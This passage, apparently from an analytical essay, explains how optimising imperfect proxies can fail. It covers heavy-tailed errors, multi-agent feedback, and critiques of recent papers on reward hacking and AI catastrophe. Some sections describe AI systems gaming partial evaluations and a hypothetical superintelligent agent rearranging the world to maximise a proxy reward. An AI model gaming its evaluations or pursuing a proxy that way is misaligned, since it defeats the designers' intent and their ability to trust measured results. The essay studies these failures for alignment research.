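A proxy can also include every part of the goal and still be inaccurate. Let the measure be $M = G + \xi$, where $\xi$ is an error. If $G$ and $\xi$ are independent and normal with equal variance, as in the earlier example of exam scores, the expected $G$ at a score of $M = 4$ is only 2. Choosing the highest scores still maximises expected $G$.

This depends on very large errors being very rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies what happens when they are more common, as in a heavy-tailed distribution, where errors become rarer only slowly as they get larger. In a power law, for example, doubling the size of an error might make it eight times rarer, however large it already is.

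The following illustration uses two kinds of error they examine. $G$ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and the correlation between $M$ and $G$ is 0.9 in both columns. The exponential error becomes rarer by a constant factor with each additional unit of size. The power-law error has the eightfold decline just described.

| Share of candidates selected, by highest $M$ | Average $G$ with exponential error | Average $G$ with power-law error |
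|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top 10% | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Top 1% | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Top 0.001% | 0.86 | 0.53 |

Stricter selection stops helping when the error is exponential, but it does no harm. When the error follows a power law, the very highest scores are almost entirely error. At most 1 point of a score of 8 can come from $G$, and an error of 8 is nearly as likely as an error of 7, so we can infer almost nothing about $G$ from the score. Selecting the top 0.001% is hardly better than choosing at random. We can't detect this from the overall correlation of 0.9, which mostly reflects ordinary candidates.

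El-Mhamdi and Hoang conclude that a correlation of 0.9 justifies selecting only down to about the top 49%. That rule is too strict for the example in the table, where $G$ improves until the selected share falls to about 11%. But they are right that a high correlation does not make unlimited selection safe.

If the goal and the errors both have heavy tails, the heavier one determines how well the measure tracks the goal among the highest scorers. The measure is an excellent guide in that group when exceptional candidates are more common than exceptional errors, but it becomes negatively correlated with the goal when the errors have a much heavier tail.

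The error so far has been independent of the goal, but El-Mhamdi and Hoang also constructed a case where it depends on the goal. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of $G$, but its extreme values are most common where $G$ is worst. Selecting higher and higher scores therefore makes outcomes worse without limit.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption of independence more generally and distinguished four cases:

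| Case | What happens to the average $G$ as the required $M$ rises |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | it approaches its maximum, and $M$ stays informative among those selected |
| Benign | it approaches its maximum, although $M$ and $G$ become uncorrelated among those selected |
| Weak | it stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | it falls to its minimum |

Majka and El-Mhamdi use "strong" and "weak" differently from the earlier paper by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, which calls an effect strong if further selection lowers $G$. The effect in the power-law column above is strong by that definition but weak by Majka and El-Mhamdi's, because $G$ falls back to its original average and not to its minimum.

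The normal case is benign. Let $a$ be the variance of $G$, $b$ the variance of the error and $c$ their covariance. For a high threshold $m$,

$$E[G \mid M > m] \approx \frac{a + c}{a + b + 2c}\, m.$$

With equal variances and no covariance, this is $m/2$, as in the exam example. The numerator $a + c$ is the covariance between the goal and the measure. So if both follow normal distributions and the measure has any positive correlation with the goal at the start, stronger selection keeps improving the goal, even if the error depends on the goal.

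In Majka and El-Mhamdi's strong case, the goal $G$ is exponentially distributed, and the error follows a power law and is large mainly when $G$ is close to zero. The average $G$ then shrinks in proportion to $1/m^{b-1}$, where $m$ is the threshold and $b$ now measures how quickly large errors become rare. Doubling the threshold cuts the average $G$ to a quarter when $b = 3$ and to an eighth when $b = 4$. A lighter tail does more harm here, whereas it does less harm when errors are independent of the goal. But Majka and El-Mhamdi built the link between large errors and low values of $G$ into this example, so it shows that such a link can matter more than the tail but doesn't show that such links are common.

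### Accurate measures among interacting agents

Agents can make the group worse off even when their measures contain no error. Under equal division in the bar problem, each agent saw its own share exactly, but a move could reduce the others' total reward by more than the mover gained. Factored rewards prevent this, but more accurate measurement does not help.

A factored reward can become less effective as the group grows. In the version of the bar problem where only one night has any value, Wolpert and colleagues found that equal division did badly with any number of agents. Giving every agent the total as its reward worked well in small groups but less well in larger ones, where each agent's own effect was harder to detect.

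Agents can also do harm by responding alike. Suppose $X$ of $n$ agents choose some option, and the outcome $G(X)$ is highest when $X$ equals its average, $\mu$. For moderate fluctuations,

$$E[G(X)] \approx G(\mu) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, G''(\mu)\, \mathrm{Var}(X).$$

The second derivative $G''$ is negative at a peak, so the expected loss is proportional to the variance of $X$. If 100 agents each go to the bar with a probability of 60%, average attendance is 60, whether or not their choices are correlated. The variance is 24 if they choose independently, but a correlation of just 0.01 between any two agents' choices nearly doubles it, to about 48. If all the agents follow the same signal and always make the same choice, the variance is 2,400.

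Average attendance is therefore a poor sign of how well such a group is doing. *Shedding light on El Farol* shows that average attendance reaches the bar's capacity even if the agents are simple automata with no intelligence. The formula also explains why crowding is sometimes harmless. The language-model agents that all chose the larger server lost nothing when it had room for all their jobs, because one more job there did not slow down the rest.

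Harm can also arise when the agents' actions change the signal they respond to. Suppose that when the signal rises by one unit, the agents' response raises the next signal by $g$ units. After $t$ steps, a disturbance of size $d$ has become $d\,g^t$. With $g = 0.5$, 3% of it is left after five steps, but with $g = 1.5$ it has grown more than sevenfold. A bank too small to move prices has a $g$ of almost zero, so it can safely rely on its estimate of risk until it grows or many other banks adopt the same rule.

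El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender system with this kind of feedback. The user has an underlying preference, but everything they have already seen shifts their current preference. After each item, the user reports whether they want the next one to be higher or lower on a scale, and the algorithm adjusts by a certain step. El-Mhamdi and Hoang drew 100,000 step sizes at random and scored each one on the user's satisfaction over 100 rounds and on a test that gave the underlying preference ten times too much weight, and so underestimated the influence of past recommendations.

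The two scores had a correlation of 0.8, but the step size that did best on the test gave a satisfaction of only 986, compared with 56,539 for the best step size. Though El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not regard this simple example as compelling evidence about real systems, it shows why good results on past data are weak evidence that an algorithm will work well when it changes its users' behaviour.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

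Optimising a proxy does no harm while the proxy can improve without making anything else worse. The blog post *Constructing Goodhart* uses the old story of a Soviet factory that was judged by the number of nails it made, and so made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. It points out that a factory with a badly chosen mould might be making nails that are far too big, in which case a smaller mould would improve both their number and their size. Harm becomes possible at the Pareto frontier, where nothing can improve without making something else worse. Most organisations are probably close to this frontier, because people rarely argue about changes that have no drawbacks and so have already made them. Even there, a factory that makes a few perfect nails may benefit from making more, at some loss of quality.

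Whether a proxy is safe also depends on the decision it guides. In the simplified factory, the number of machines affects the value of the output only through the number of nails. The nail count is therefore a good guide to how many machines to run, but a bad guide to the shape of the mould, because the shape also affects the size of the nails. A regulator can sometimes keep an imperfect measure and limit what the agents may change, so that every remaining way to raise the measure also serves the goal.

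Features that a measure omits can improve along with it. In the markets that Pilgrim and colleagues simulated, longer answers tended to be more accurate, so charging for tokens was harmful. Rewarding longer answers would probably have raised accuracy, at least until agents started to pad them.

Random error is also no reason to stop optimising a measure, provided that the error is unrelated to the goal and extreme errors are rare enough. *Constructing Goodhart* reports that most people who tried to build a simple example of Goodhart's law concluded that adding noise to the goal is usually not enough to make optimisation harmful.

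### Is proxy failure unavoidable?

Several recent papers argue that strongly optimising an imperfect measure must fail, or very probably will, but they differ in how much harm they claim it does.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the economics of multitasking to AI. In their model, the quality of an AI system's work has $N$ dimensions, and the evaluation covers only $K$ of them. The system divides limited effort among all $N$, giving some weight to the evaluation and some to its designer's true priorities, which it has partly absorbed. They prove that it always puts too little effort into the dimensions that the evaluation leaves out.

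"Too little" here means less than in the best possible allocation. Suppose two dimensions matter equally, quality in each is the square root of the effort spent on it, and the evaluation covers only one. If the system gives equal weight to the evaluation and to the designer's priorities, it spends 80 of a budget of 100 on the evaluated dimension and 20 on the other. Total quality is 13.4, which is 5% below the 14.1 from an even split. The distortion is unavoidable in this model, but a more capable system still does better work. With a budget of 400, quality doubles in both dimensions, including the one that isn't evaluated.

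The proof also assumes that the evaluation ignores some dimensions of quality completely, which goes beyond the axioms that Wang and Huang call undeniable. The axioms restrict the form of the evaluation only by requiring it to have fewer dimensions than quality does. A single number that correctly added up all the dimensions would meet this requirement, and a system that maximised it would make no mistakes.

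They also argue that the problem grows as AI systems get more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. If every pair matters, 10 tools create at least 55 dimensions of quality and 100 tools at least 5,050. With five checks per tool, coverage falls from about 91% to 10%. But this calculation counts every dimension equally. If most interactions matter little, the loss in quality may stay small even as coverage approaches zero.

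*Photons = Tokens* (2026) likewise calls the distortion a structural feature of optimising imperfect metrics. In the model behind this claim, the genuine share of any gain in the measure is fixed at the square of the measure's correlation with the goal. The rest is waste, which grows without limit as the optimiser chooses from more candidates. *Photons = Tokens* concludes that stronger optimisation does not help, but its formulas imply that it does. In this model, which is the benign case, going from 100 candidates to 10,000 increases both the waste and the genuine gain by about 40%.

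Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that no formal objective fully captures what an AI developer wants, and that no trained model fully satisfies its objective, because data, computing power and the model itself are limited. They consider the strong Goodhart effect, where further optimisation makes results worse by the standard of the intended goal, a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI. They call for a limit on optimisation because nobody can tell in advance where the harm would begin.

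A gap is hard to deny, but it leads to the strong effect only if the error has a heavy enough tail or an unfavourable link to the goal. Maier and colleagues expect a heavy tail because the error can grow in the many directions that the objective leaves open. They do not prove this, and having many directions could instead produce a light tail, since the sum of many small independent errors is close to normally distributed. They also acknowledge that the mathematical results they rely on cover only particular distributions.

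Feedback is a better reason to expect heavy tails. In the model of borrowing funds, price changes were close to normally distributed until the funds could borrow, and then very large falls became much more common. Maier and colleagues mention that AI models can change the data they later learn from, but leave this out of their main argument because they consider the research too preliminary. Without feedback, the argument for a limit rests mainly on our not knowing which case we are in. That uncertainty is a reasonable ground for caution when the possible harm is irreversible, but it doesn't show that the harm is likely.

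Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, state exact conditions for a catastrophe. They compare two kinds of ignorance. A robot that acts at random will probably fall over and do little harm. A superintelligent robot that maximises a meaningless reward may rearrange the whole world to get it. Let $q$ be a value slightly above what the second robot achieves on average, and let $V$ be the lowest value that counts as safe. Let $p$ be the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. For the result to be safe, the objective must contain at least

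$$\frac{1}{p}\left[V \log_2 \frac{V}{q} + (1 - V)\log_2 \frac{1 - V}{1 - q}\right]$$

bits of information about what the designer wants. The factor $1/p$ is there because the designer has to provide alternatives in case an outcome turns out to be unreachable.

Marklund and colleagues argue that this number is impossibly large in practice. For a coding agent, they suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to list millions or billions of outcomes. But by their own analysis, the relevant quantity is the information needed to pick out a safe outcome, which depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long their descriptions are. With $V = 0.5$, $q = 0.01$ and $p$ equal to one in a million, the formula gives about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes. The requirement becomes impractically large only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare or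 each one is much harder to reach.

The proof also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns how bad a one-hour blackout is learns nothing about how bad a two-hour blackout is. Marklund and colleagues call this a limitation and extend the result to groups of outcomes that all have the same value. They argue that the factor $1/p$ would stay about as large, because similar outcomes tend to be reachable in the same circumstances. This argument is less convincing for broad groups, because an agent that cannot produce one exact sequence of events on a power grid may still be almost certain to find some way to keep the power on.

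They also prove a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designer can provide, there is some proxy that an agent can optimise to a limited degree and do better than an agent that knows nothing. The proof requires only that some of the best uninformed choices can turn out better than others. It does not show which proxy to use or when to stop optimising.
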